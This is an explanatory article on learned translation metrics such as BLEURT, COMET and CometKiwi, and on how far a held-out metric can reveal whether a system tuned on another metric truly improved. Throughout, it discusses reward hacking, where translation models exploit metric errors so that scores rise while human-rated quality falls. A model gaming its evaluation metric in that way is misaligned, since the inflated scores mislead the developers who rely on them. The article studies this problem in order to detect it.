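# Checking translation models tuned on learned metrics with a held-out metric such as BLEURT

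## Learned translation metrics and how systems are tuned on them

Machine translation researchers measure progress mostly with automatic metrics, programs that score a translation in place of a human judge. Many of these are now learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. Developers also use these metrics to tune translation systems, either by training a model to score highly or by keeping only its highest-scoring outputs. A tuned system tends to do well on the tuning metric whether or not its translations have improved, because it may have learned to exploit the metric's errors. Researchers therefore also report a held-out metric that was not used for tuning, often BLEURT, which Google released in 2020.

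*Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case from the translation company LILT. The researchers took a model that translates from English into 30 languages and trained it to favour translations that score high on CometKiwi, a learned metric. On the FLORES+ test set, the model's average CometKiwi score rose from 0.8387 to 0.8508, as intended, and its BLEURT score rose from 0.7614 to 0.7790. The researchers use BLEURT to check for reward hacking, meaning gains on CometKiwi at the expense of real performance. Whether a BLEURT rise of less than 0.02 is good evidence against reward hacking depends on what BLEURT measures and how much it has in common with CometKiwi.

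### What the metrics compute

The older metrics are lexical. BLEU, from 2002, counts the sequences of words in a candidate translation that also occur in a reference, a human translation of the same sentence. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters. Neither needs training data, but both penalise good paraphrases because they reward only matching words or characters. *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT* (Sellam and Parikh, 2020), Google's announcement of BLEURT, gives an example of a candidate that is close to the reference in meaning but gets a lower BLEU score than a worse candidate with more of the reference's words.

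A learned metric predicts a rating instead of counting matches. Its makers start from a pre-trained language model, a network that has already picked up general patterns of language from a large body of text, and train it further on translations that people have rated. BLEURT has the simplest design. The language model turns the reference and the candidate into a single vector $v$, and a linear layer turns the vector into a score:

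$$\hat{y} = Wv + b$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the language model itself so as to minimise the average squared gap between the predicted score and the human rating $y$ over $N$ examples:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

COMET, the most widely used family of learned metrics, also takes the source sentence as input. Quality estimation (QE) metrics, such as CometKiwi, score a translation using only the source text, not a reference. QE suits tuning well because it works on text that nobody has translated yet. However, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that CometKiwi cannot detect whether a translation is in the right language because it uses no reference.

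Most of the human ratings come from WMT, the yearly machine translation conference and evaluation campaign. In direct assessment (DA), non-expert annotators give each translation a number from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional raters mark each stretch of text that contains an error and label its category and severity. The segment's score is the sum of its error weights. MQM takes far more labour. In *MetricX-23*, Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) count over two million raw DA ratings for 2015 to 2021, across 40 language pairs, but only roughly 114,000 MQM ratings for 2020 and 2021, in three pairs. They consider the DA ratings much lower in quality and use MQM ratings from a later year to evaluate their own metric.

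A learned metric picks up biases from the ratings it is trained on. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET without the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German examples, its average score for the same set of English–German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A learned metric can also give wrong scores to inputs unlike its training data. The same researchers gave COMET-22 a file of empty lines in place of German translations. A human rater would have scored the empty lines zero, but COMET-22 gave them 0.335 on average, compared with 0.837 for a real system. In a few cases across their test sets, an empty line scored higher than a genuine translation.

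Researchers accept this because learned metrics still track human judgement better than counting matching words does. They measure this agreement at the system level, by ranking whole systems on their average scores over a test set, and at the segment level, by ranking translations of a single sentence or passage. *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) averages both kinds of agreement over three language pairs and reports 0.589 for BLEU, 0.640 for CometKiwi and 0.686 for BLEURT-20, the current version of BLEURT. As a held-out metric, BLEU has the advantage of sharing no training ratings with any learned metric, but it is a weaker guide to quality.

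### How a metric enters a system

The usual baseline for generating a translation is greedy decoding, in which the model produces the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step. Beam search, a common refinement, follows several probable continuations in parallel. Neither method uses a quality metric, but developers have found several places to add one.

Developers can use a learned metric as early as the training data, by scoring their sentence pairs with a QE metric and discarding those with low scores. Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, scored 295.8 million English–German pairs with the QE version of MetricX, another Google metric, and in one experiment kept only the higher-scoring half. Their own method keeps every pair and attaches a token for one of ten quality levels. At translation time they add the token for the top level,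 and the model produces the kind of output it has learned to associate with high scores. No metric runs at that stage, but MetricX has already shaped the result through training, so the researchers warn that their MetricX scores may be inflated, and they rely mainly on COMET.

Reranking chooses among a model's outputs without changing the model. The system samples a list of candidates, scores each one with a quality estimation (QE) metric, and returns the one with the highest score. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

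Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also chooses among candidates, but with a metric that needs references. Ideally it would pick the translation that scores best on average against all the translations people might write. Nobody knows that distribution, so the model's own samples stand in for it:

$$h^{\text{MBR}} = \underset{y \in \mathcal{Y}}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{Y}} u(y, r)$$

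Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of sampled translations and $u(y,r)$ is the metric's score for candidate $y$ with sample $r$ as the reference. The selected candidate is the one closest to the rest of the set according to the metric. Comparing $M$ candidates takes $M^2$ runs of the metric, so the recommended 100 to 1,000 candidates require between ten thousand and a million runs per sentence. Tomani and colleagues use BLEURT as $u$ in their MBR experiments, so a high BLEURT score for those outputs is not independent evidence of their quality.

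Minimum risk training changes the model's weights. For each source sentence $x$ the trainer samples translations from the model $\pi_\theta$, scores them against the reference $r$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the expected loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[-u(y, r)\right]$$

Tuning makes translations with above-average scores more probable, including any that the metric overrates. Repeated updates can make these overrated translations much more probable.

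Preference optimisation works from pairs of translations, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)]\big), \qquad a(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $a(y)$ is how far training has raised the log-probability of translation $y$ above the copy's, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the constant $\beta$ governs how closely the new model stays to the copy. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the better translation relative to the worse one, compared with where it started. DPO was designed for pairs that people had ranked. Uhlig and colleagues let CometKiwi do the ranking, and that is how it became the tuning metric in their experiment.

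These routes can be combined. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023) reports that after preference training based on MBR, a model using plain beam search scored about as well on BLEURT and COMET as the original model did with MBR decoding, which takes much more computation.

Tuning on an evaluation metric is much older than learned metrics. Developers of statistical translation systems, which preceded neural ones, routinely set their systems' weights to maximise BLEU on a development set. Tomani and colleagues trace reranking back to 2004, when Shen and colleagues trained a model to rank candidate translations to get the best score on a reference-based metric.

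### How Google built BLEURT

The first BLEURT had to cope with a shortage of ratings. When Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, prepared their metric for the WMT 2017 test, they had 5,360 rated examples to train on. They also worried about drift: translation systems improve, and a metric that learned from ratings of 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019. (Tuning on a metric plausibly causes a drift of its own, since it produces translations unlike those the raters saw.)

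The researchers trained BLEURT in three stages, starting with BERT, an English language model. In the second stage, the warm-up, they trained it on artificial data made by randomly altering 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia. They used BERT to fill in blanked-out words, translation models to translate sentences into another language and back, and a script to drop words. This gave about 6.5 million pairs of an original and an altered sentence. No human rated these pairs, so the model learned to predict the outputs of existing tools, including BLEU, the similarity measure BERTScore, and a classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In the last stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on WMT's human ratings. The warm-up raised the average rank correlation with human ratings on the WMT 2017 data from 59.8 to 62.5 on a scale of 100, compared with 32.4 for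 sentence-level BLEU.

That version handled only English. Later in the year Sellam, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English*, extended it to other languages by starting from a multilingual BERT. Early experiments with a multilingual warm-up were inconclusive, so they skipped it and trained directly on the human ratings. Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, switched to RemBERT, a larger model pre-trained on 104 languages, and found that model size matters a good deal when a metric scores languages for which it has no ratings.

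BLEURT-20 came out of that work, and Google Research has recommended it since October 2021. According to the release notes, *BLEURT Checkpoints*, it is a 32-layer RemBERT that Google fine-tuned on about 430,000 rated sentence pairs from WMT 2015 to 2019. Google also added about 160,000 synthetic pairs, made up of "perfect" translations that copy the reference and "catastrophic" ones made of random tokens. The training described in the notes does not include the Wikipedia warm-up. BLEURT-20 has the original's basic design and source of ratings but uses a different language model and different synthetic data, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

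Papers do not always make clear which version of BLEURT they used. Uhlig and colleagues write "BLEURT" and cite the 2020 paper, but they use the label "BLEURT-20" in one figure. They must have used the later model or something close to it, because the original could not have scored translations into 30 languages other than English.

### Which metrics are related

The table sets out where the main metrics come from. XLM-R, InfoXLM, RemBERT and mT5 are all multilingual language models.

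| Metric | Maker | Pre-trained model | Inputs besides the translation | Human ratings in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | Google | RemBERT | Reference | WMT ratings, 2015–2019 |
| COMET-22 | Unbabel and IST | XLM-R (public version) | Source and reference | DA; the full ensemble also uses word labels derived from MQM |
| CometKiwi (2022) | Unbabel and IST | InfoXLM (public version); some accounts name RemBERT | Source | DA |
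| MetricX-23 | Google | mT5-XXL | Reference; source in the QE version | DA, 2015–2020; MQM, 2020–2021 |
| chrF | Popović | None | Reference | None |

Unbabel is a translation company and IST is a technical university, both in Lisbon. *COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the metric entered at WMT, which combines two models, one of them trained on MQM error marks. Most people download a single model instead, which Unbabel made the default in its software. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) combines the COMET framework with OpenKiwi, an earlier QE system. xCOMET is a newer metric in the same family.

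BLEURT is a less independent check on a system tuned with MetricX than on one tuned with COMET, because MetricX is its closest relative among learned metrics. Tomani and colleagues, most of them at Google, describe MetricX as an extension of BLEURT, and Markus Freitag worked on both the multilingual BLEURT of 2020 and MetricX-23. BLEURT and MetricX-23 join the candidate and the reference into one input, whereas COMET encodes them separately. Both were trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2019, and both also needed artificial examples. Juraska and colleagues found that without such examples MetricX-23 did not reliably score a candidate identical to the reference above a machine translation. The two metrics use different language models, however, and MetricX has since moved further from BLEURT. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) presents a hybrid that accepts the source, the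 reference or both, and *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes the successor that Google entered at WMT the following year.

BLEURT is also only partly independent of COMET. Different teams built the two metrics on different language models, but both were trained on human ratings from the same WMT campaigns, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes.

It is also unclear which language model CometKiwi is built on. *MetaMetrics-MT* describes it as fine-tuned from RemBERT, which would give it the same language model as BLEURT-20, but also says that the 2023 version "replaces InfoXLM" with a larger XLM-R, which implies that the public 2022 version used InfoXLM. If so, the LILT experiment tuned and checked its model with metrics built on different language models. The two metrics also use different inputs, since CometKiwi compares the translation with the source and BLEURT-20 compares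 it with the reference. Uhlig and colleagues also report a gain on COMET-22, from 0.8741 to 0.8873, but COMET-22 has the same makers and framework as CometKiwi, so the BLEURT result is more informative.

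## What a rise or fall on a held-out metric implies

When LILT's researchers checked their CometKiwi-tuned model with BLEURT, they assumed that the two metrics make different mistakes. If BLEURT does not overrate the same translations as CometKiwi, a model that has merely learned to exploit CometKiwi should gain nothing on BLEURT, so a BLEURT gain points to better translations. The more mistakes the two metrics share, the weaker this argument becomes.

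### Private and shared errors

Suppose a system produces $n$ candidate translations of a sentence. Write each candidate's score on the tuning metric as $M$ and its score on the held-out metric as $H$:

$$M = q + s + e_1, \qquad H = q + s + e_2$$

Here $q$ is the candidate's quality as a careful human rater would judge it. The shared error $s$ is the deviation from that judgment common to both metrics. The private errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ each affect only one metric and are independent of everything else. The model is an illustration with invented numbers and assumes that all four quantities are jointly normal.

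Reranking keeps the candidate with the highest $M$. On average, that candidate beats a typical one by $k \cdot \mathrm{SD}(M)$, where SD is the standard deviation and $k$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for $n = 20$. Under a normal distribution, every other quantity rises in proportion to its covariance with $M$. The average gains on $H$ and in quality are therefore

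$$\Delta H = k\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q+s)}{\mathrm{SD}(M)}, \qquad \Delta q = k\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Cov}(q,s)}{\mathrm{SD}(M)}$$

The private error $e_1$ appears in neither numerator, so it cannot raise $H$, though it does make the selection noisier. The table gives the gains from choosing the best of 20 candidates when $q$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ each have a variance of 1.

| Shared error | Var(s) | Cov(q, s) | Gain on M | Gain on H | Gain in quality |
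|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Unrelated to quality | 1 | 0 | 3.23 | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| Opposed to quality | 4 | −1.2 | 3.54 | 2.56 | −0.20 |

When the two metrics share no error, the gain on $H$ equals the gain in quality, and half of the gain on $M$ is error private to $M$. When they share an error unrelated to quality, the gain on $H$ is twice the gain in quality. In the bottom row, both metrics overrate a trait such as stiff, literal wording, and candidates with that trait tend to be worse. The gain on $H$ is then the largest of the three, although the translations get slightly worse. Ranking the three cases by their gain on $H$ reverses their order by gain in quality.

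Checking with a held-out metric therefore removes errors specific to the tuning metric, but not errors the two metrics share. Sampling more candidates does not help, because a larger $n$ raises $k$ and multiplies both gains by the same factor.

Under the model, selecting by a metric lowers quality only on the extreme assumption that, among the candidates, better translations get lower scores on average. If the metric correlates positively with quality, selecting by it always helps at least a little under the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models tuned against a learned model of human preferences, makes this point about a simpler version in which the score is the true reward plus independent noise. The true reward should then always rise with the score. It did not always do so in the experiments, so either the noise broke the assumptions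 or some other failure was at work. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also uses the noise model, with normal distributions, to study best-of-$n$ selection.

Translation systems could go wrong in the same way. A covariance measured on an ordinary system's candidates may not hold after thousands of training updates, when the model may produce outputs that both metrics misjudge. Preference tuning carries more of this risk than reranking 20 candidates, since reranking can only choose among the untuned model's outputs.

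### Why a fall is ambiguous

In the model, $H$ never falls, because $\mathrm{Var}(q+s)$ cannot be negative. If a real held-out metric falls by more than chance would explain, one of the assumptions has failed, and the meaning of the fall depends on which one. The tuning metric's private error may be negatively correlated with quality, so that the system has learned habits that raise $M$ but make the translation worse. Researchers who treat a fall as a sign of over-optimisation usually have this explanation in mind.

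The held-out metric's private error may instead be the one that is negatively correlated with quality. In the case with no shared error, suppose $e_2$ has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.2 with $q$. Choosing the best of 20 candidates by $M$ still raises quality by 1.32, but it lowers $H$ by 0.26. This could happen if the held-out metric penalises good paraphrases, as BLEURT might when a tuned system's wording is better than the reference's but unlike it.

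*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) gives an example of such a fall. When the researchers added instructions to the translation task, scores from a language model judge rose, but XCOMET-XL fell by 0.014 to 0.049 across five languages and chrF++ fell by 3.7 to 11.1 points. The judge and the COMET metric disagreed in 21 to 50 percent of cases on conversation and social media, compared with about 10 percent on more formal text. The researchers found better but more informal translations with lower COMET scores, and they note that the references were rather formal. The judge may also be wrong in some of these cases, since it is a language model and not a human rater.

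Idioms cause similar trouble. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) compares the scores that quality estimation (QE) metrics give to literal and idiomatic renderings. The QE version of MetricX-23 is severely biased towards literal renderings. Among conventional QE metrics, only the two larger sizes of MetricX-24 reliably score idiomatic renderings higher. A developer who tuned on one of those two and checked with MetricX-23 might see the MetricX-23 score fall because the idioms had improved. If both the tuning metric and the held-out metric favored literal renderings, both scores could rise as the idioms got worse. These findings do not apply directly to BLEURT, which uses a reference and so, unlike a QE metric, can reward an idiom that the reference also uses.

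### Evidence from biomedical text

The WMT ratings behind both BLEURT and COMET come largely from news, so both metrics may misjudge other kinds of text.

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested metrics on a different kind of text, abstracts of academic papers. They took translations in 11 language directions from 21 participants in WMT's 2021 biomedical task. Professionals wrote new references, and linguists with medical experience marked errors under an MQM scheme, which gave about 25,000 ratings. The researchers then compared each metric with the human ratings on this set and on the WMT 2022 set using Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 for identical order and 0 for unrelated order.

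| Metric | Trained on human ratings | τ on WMT text | τ on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 (DA model) | Yes | 0.304 | 0.269 |
| COMET-21 (MQM model) | Yes | 0.328 | 0.249 |
| BLEURT | Yes | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| BERTScore | No | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| BLEU | No | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| chrF | No | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| TER (counts edits) | No | 0.140 | 0.100 |

All seven learned metrics in the study correlated less with human ratings on biomedical text, while most metrics that don't use human ratings in training correlated somewhat more. Raw correlations from two test sets are hard to compare because people may find one set harder to rate. The study therefore measured each metric's lead over the average of BLEU, chrF and TER. COMET-22's lead shrank from 0.162 to 0.101, and BLEURT went from 0.072 above the average to 0.068 below it. COMET still had the highest correlation on biomedical text.

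BLEURT's figure is low even on WMT text, although *MetaMetrics-MT* reports strong results for BLEURT-20. The study with the low figure cites only the 2020 BLEURT paper, so it may have used an older version, and BLEURT-20 might lose less.

Further experiments with COMET suggest where the weakness comes from. When the researchers gave XLM-R, the language model inside COMET, extra training on biomedical text, BERTScore built on the same model improved from 0.227 to 0.243, but COMET did not improve. Human ratings did help. A thousand biomedical ratings raised COMET's correlation on the biomedical set from 0.287 to 0.313, and six thousand raised it to 0.328. COMET's weakness on medical text thus came from the ratings it had learned from and not from its language model. That is bad news for BLEURT as a check on COMET, because the ratings are what the two metrics have in common. (Two metrics built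 on the same language model may have further errors in common.)

Still, a loss of correlation does not show that two metrics share errors. Both can get worse on medical text by making unrelated mistakes, and each would then remain a useful check on the other. The biomedical study shows that learned metrics fail on the same kind of text, which makes shared errors plausible, but it does not report whether they misjudge the same translations in the same direction.

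### Later tests of the same question

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of the biomedical result. It points out that BLEU's own accuracy varies by domain, so a lead over BLEU is not a fixed standard. On English–Russian biomedical text, BLEU beats a trivial baseline by nearly 20 points of accuracy, but on WMT news it barely beats that baseline. The researchers suspect that biomedical language is literal and formulaic and so suits a metric that counts matching words. If so, the learned metrics' lead shrank partly because BLEU does better on biomedical text. Kendall's τ also handles ties poorly, and ties are common in the biomedical set because 72 percent of its segments contain no error. When the researchers scored the Chinese–English portion with a method that allows for ties, no metric consistently beat a baseline that called every comparison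 a tie.

Their own experiment controls for more by having the same six systems translate news, medical documents and shift workers' log entries from pharmaceutical and chemical plants, and having the same annotators rate all three kinds of text within each language pair. The dataset has 18,800 error annotations of translations from English into German, Korean and Chinese. The experiment tested only QE metrics, among them CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX-24, and did not include BLEURT. When judged segment by segment against a single annotator, the metrics looked about as good on the unseen text as on news, but noise in the individual ratings hid a weakness that appeared at the system level. There, annotators agreed with one another almost perfectly on the plant logs, at 0.96 or higher, while the metrics mostly reached between 0.78 and 0.87.

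One part of this study tests directly for shared error. If several raters make independent mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of them. On German news translations, agreement between human annotators rose from 0.55 to 0.66 when Schmidt and colleagues averaged the scores of pairs of annotators. They then averaged four metrics and found no meaningful improvement in agreement with the human ratings. They conclude that the metrics' errors are correlated. In the model above, averaging four metrics would cut the variance of the private errors to a quarter and leave $s$ unchanged, so the lack of improvement suggests that $s$ makes up most of the error. *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024), which analyzes MBR decoding, gives the general rule that the squared error of an averaged score is the average squared error of the individual scores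 minus the spread among them. Metrics that make the same errors have little spread, so averaging them reduces the error only slightly.

The averaging test covers one language pair and does not show whether the metrics' shared error favours better or worse translations. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) gives a rare example of it favouring worse ones. The paper compares ways of translating Russian memes into English, including one in which the translator works from an analysis of the meme. On the meme passages, three neural QE metrics tended to rank unaided translation among the best methods and translation with the analysis among the worst, the reverse of the human ranking. They gave higher scores to translations close to the source. A developer who tuned on one of these metrics and checked with another could therefore get the result in the bottom row of the table, at least on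 memes. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that, in a manual comparison on more ordinary text, automatic metrics agreed with human judgement in most cases but again tended to overrate literal translation.

Learned metrics sometimes work well on unfamiliar material. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) finds that MetricX and COMET agree with human ratings much better than BLEU and chrF++ do, although neither learned metric had Esperanto in its fine-tuning data. Some errors are also likely to be specific to one metric. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) describes an English sentence with a blank in it, as in a language exercise. CometKiwi gave 78.89 to a German translation that kept the blank and 84.20 to one that filled it with an invented word. BLEURT could plausibly catch this mistake because it would compare the translation with a reference that kept the blank.

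### Whether, how much, and which system

A developer may use a held-out metric to judge whether quality rose, how much it rose, or which of two tuned systems is better. The same BLEURT score can be good evidence for answering one of these questions and nearly useless for another.

A clear gain on $H$ is fairly good evidence that quality rose. It misleads only when the shared error is large and opposed to quality. On news and similar text, where learned metrics have long correlated positively with human ratings, that would take a special cause, such as prolonged tuning. There is less reason for confidence with memes or plant logs.

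Metric scores alone cannot show how much quality improved, because they cannot separate quality from shared error. In the table's middle row, $q$ and $s$ each have a variance of 1. If $q$ had a variance of 2 and there were no shared error, $M$ and $H$ would have the same distributions and the same correlation, and $H$ would again gain 2.16. Quality would also gain 2.16, twice as much as in the middle row. A high correlation between COMET and BLEURT therefore does not show how much of the gain is quality, since the correlation could come from quality or from shared error. Human ratings of a sample of the outputs could distinguish the two cases, and so could another metric known to be free of the shared error.

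Comparing two systems is safest when their developers used the same tuning metric and method. The spurious share of the gain on $H$ should then be similar for both, and the one that gains more has probably improved more. The comparison becomes unreliable when one system's tuning metric is closer to $H$ than the other's. Suppose one developer reranks with the $M$ of the middle row, which shares an error with $H$, and gains 2.16 on $H$ and 1.08 in quality. A competitor reranks with an unrelated metric, $q + e_3$, whose error also has a variance of 1, and gains 1.32 on $H$ and in quality. The first developer scores much higher on $H$, although the competitor's translations are better.

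Something like this may have happened with real systems. On the German medical documents, Schmidt and colleagues' annotators placed DeepL, a commercial translator, well above X-ALMA, an openly available model. The average of CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX-24 reversed that order. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that X-ALMA and the metrics may have training data in common, or that X-ALMA's training rewarded what the metrics reward. They did not see the same bias in Korean or Chinese, where fewer human ratings exist to train on, though X-ALMA may simply be weaker in those languages.

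## Selecting translations by COMET or BLEURT: two early studies with human ratings

Two early studies selected translations with a learned metric, then scored them with other metrics and had professional translators rate them. The ratings show when a rise or fall on a held-out metric matched the translators' judgment.

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues selected translations by BLEURT score in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Neural Metrics of Translation Quality*, which they posted in November 2021 and published in the journal TACL in 2022 as *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues selected mainly by COMET and held out BLEURT in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, presented in July 2022. The first team worked at Google and the second included researchers from Unbabel and IST, so each team tuned on a metric from its own institution.

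Both studies predate the common use of large language models for translation and used networks trained only to translate. The gains they found may not carry over to newer systems. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) found that with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, selecting translations by a single metric did not beat greedy decoding in human ratings.

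### Four ways of selecting with COMET

Fernandes and colleagues compared beam search with four ways of choosing among a model's candidates:

- COMET-QE reranking uses COMET-QE, the QE version of COMET.
- Tuned reranking scores each candidate with a weighted sum of four QE metrics, including COMET-QE, and the translation model's own log-probability. The weights are those that gave the highest COMET score on a validation set.
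- MBR decoding uses COMET as its metric.
- Two-stage selection makes a shortlist by tuned reranking and then applies MBR decoding with COMET to the shortlist.

They tried all four on large and small models. The large models came from Facebook's winning entry at WMT 2019 and were trained on over 20 million sentence pairs, plus 100 million sentences machine-translated back into English. The researchers tested these models on the WMT 2020 news test, translating from English into German and Russian. They trained the small models themselves on a little over 200,000 sentence pairs from IWSLT 2017, a collection of translated talks, and tested them on English–German and English–French. Reranking chose from 200 candidates and MBR decoding from 50.

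The held-out metric was BLEURT-20, which has WMT ratings but not its language model in common with COMET.

On the large models, selection raised COMET and BLEURT but lowered BLEU, in some cases sharply. To find out whether the translations had really improved, the researchers hired professional translators to rate 300 sentences for each dataset, none longer than 30 words. The translators saw the competing versions side by side in random order and rated each from 1 (no overlap in meaning with the source) to 5 (the same meaning in natural language).

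### Sixteen comparisons with beam search

Four methods on four datasets give 16 comparisons with the baseline. The table shows how much each method changed BLEU, BLEURT and the mean human rating. An asterisk marks a rating gain reported in the paper as statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Dataset | Selection method | BLEU | BLEURT | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT20 English–German | COMET-QE reranking | −6.18 | +0.0081 | −0.09 |
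| | Tuned reranking | −1.75 | +0.0170 | +0.05 |
| | MBR decoding | −2.97 | +0.0101 | −0.01 |
| | Two-stage | −1.81 | +0.0150 | +0.02 |
| WMT20 English–Russian | COMET-QE reranking | −3.54 | +0.0177 | −0.37 |
| | Tuned reranking | −1.44 | +0.0290 | +0.03 |
| | MBR decoding | −0.19 | +0.0140 | +0.04 |
| | Two-stage | −0.65 | +0.0285 | +0.10* |
| IWSLT English–German | COMET-QE reranking | −1.74 | +0.0213 | −0.01 |
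| | Tuned reranking | +1.04 | +0.0489 | +0.22* |
| | MBR decoding | +0.31 | +0.0247 | +0.11* |
| | Two-stage | +0.34 | +0.0423 | +0.15* |
| IWSLT English–French | COMET-QE reranking | −2.53 | +0.0096 | −0.29 |
| | Tuned reranking | +0.48 | +0.0488 | +0.13* |
| | MBR decoding | −0.35 | +0.0178 | +0.13* |
| | Two-stage | +0.21 | +0.0351 | +0.17* |

(The paper's own table appears to have the BLEURT and chrF columns swapped for the two IWSLT datasets. Its other tables give the same numbers under the right headings, and the differences above follow those.)

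BLEURT rose in all 16 comparisons, but the mean human rating fell in five of them: all four that used COMET-QE reranking, and the one that used MBR decoding on WMT20 English–German. A developer who checked only BLEURT would have approved all five. BLEU fell in 11 comparisons, including those five, but ratings rose in the other six. chrF did slightly better, falling in the same five and only three others.

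Many of these differences are small. Two of the five falls in ratings are only 0.01, effectively a tie, and the paper does not report whether any fall is significant. Ratings rose while BLEU fell in six cases, but the rise was significant only for two-stage selection in Russian and MBR decoding in French. The comparisons are also not independent, because each baseline appears in four of them. The strongest evidence against BLEURT comes from COMET-QE reranking, where ratings fell by 0.37 for Russian and 0.29 for French.

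The size of the change in BLEURT was more informative than its direction. The three smallest gains, up to 0.0101, all came with lower human ratings, and every gain above 0.0213 came with higher ones. BLEURT also ranked COMET-QE reranking last of the four methods on every dataset except Russian. It was therefore better at comparing tuned systems with each other than with the untuned beam search baseline. Shared error could explain this, since it inflates the BLEURT scores of all four methods but not the baseline's.

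### The failure on Russian

COMET-QE reranking for English–Russian is the clearest case of a misleading BLEURT gain. BLEURT rose from 0.6953 to 0.7130 and COMET from 0.5361 to 0.6207, but the mean human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25. BLEU and chrF also fell.

A second human evaluation supported the first. Professional translators and linguists from Unbabel's annotator pool marked errors in the WMT20 translations using a version of MQM that weights minor errors 1, major errors 5 and critical errors 10. The score computed from these totals, where higher is better, fell from 79.78 to 76.25. Most of the decline came from severe errors, with critical errors rising from 49 to 80 and major errors from 239 to 254.

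The BLEURT gain here, 0.0177, is almost the same as the 0.0176 that LILT's researchers reported for their CometKiwi-tuned model. A BLEURT gain of that size can accompany a clear loss of quality. This does not mean LILT's translations got worse, because LILT's gain came from preference training and is an average over 30 languages.

For German, the MQM scores are closer together. Tuned reranking raised the score from 95.66 to 96.20, while two-stage selection lowered it slightly to 95.44. MBR decoding lowered it to 94.38 and COMET-QE reranking to 93.47, with major errors rising from 139 to 204. Across the eight WMT20 comparisons, the MQM score rose in four and fell in four. BLEURT rose and BLEU fell in all eight, so the direction of change in either metric did not help to distinguish the improved translations from the worse ones.

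Tuned reranking also uses COMET-QE but never lowered the mean rating. It adds three other QE metrics and the model's own probability, so a translation that only COMET-QE overrates is less likely to be chosen. Fernandes and colleagues suspect overfitting to the metric in the failed cases, and warn against judging a system by the metric used to select its outputs or by a similar one.

The study also reranked candidates with each of the three other QE metrics alone, and BLEURT fell in four of those 12 comparisons. The largest fall, from 0.6532 to 0.5996, was for French with OpenKiwi-MQM, a QE metric trained to predict MQM scores. The researchers did not have people rate those outputs, so it is unclear whether the translations got worse. The falls do show that reranking with a QE metric does not automatically raise BLEURT, although BLEURT rose in every case in the main comparison. COMET-QE may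 select better translations than OpenKiwi-MQM, score translations more like BLEURT does, or both.

Another experiment swapped the roles of the two metrics on the large German model. BLEURT rose by 0.0273 when MBR decoding used BLEURT and by 0.0101 when it used COMET. COMET rose by 0.0564 when MBR decoding used COMET and by 0.0252 when it used BLEURT. Each metric rose less than half as much when held out as when used for selection.

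### Selecting by BLEURT at Google

Freitag and colleagues used MBR decoding with a 375-million-parameter model trained on about 57 million sentence pairs. They drew 1,000 samples from the model for each sentence of the WMT 2021 test set, then selected a translation with each of several metrics, including BLEU, chrF, YiSi and two versions of BLEURT. The description of the newer BLEURT version, v0.2, closely matches that of BLEURT-20. YiSi matches the words of a candidate and a reference by their vectors in a language model instead of by spelling, and it was not trained on human ratings.

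They saw three ways the method could fail. The model's samples might not represent human translations well. The metric might be unreliable when a bad sample serves as the reference. Finally, the selected translation might score well against human references and still be bad, because it is unlike anything the metric's developers had prepared it for. Scoring the output with the same metric against a human reference can check for the first two risks, but checking for the third requires human raters.

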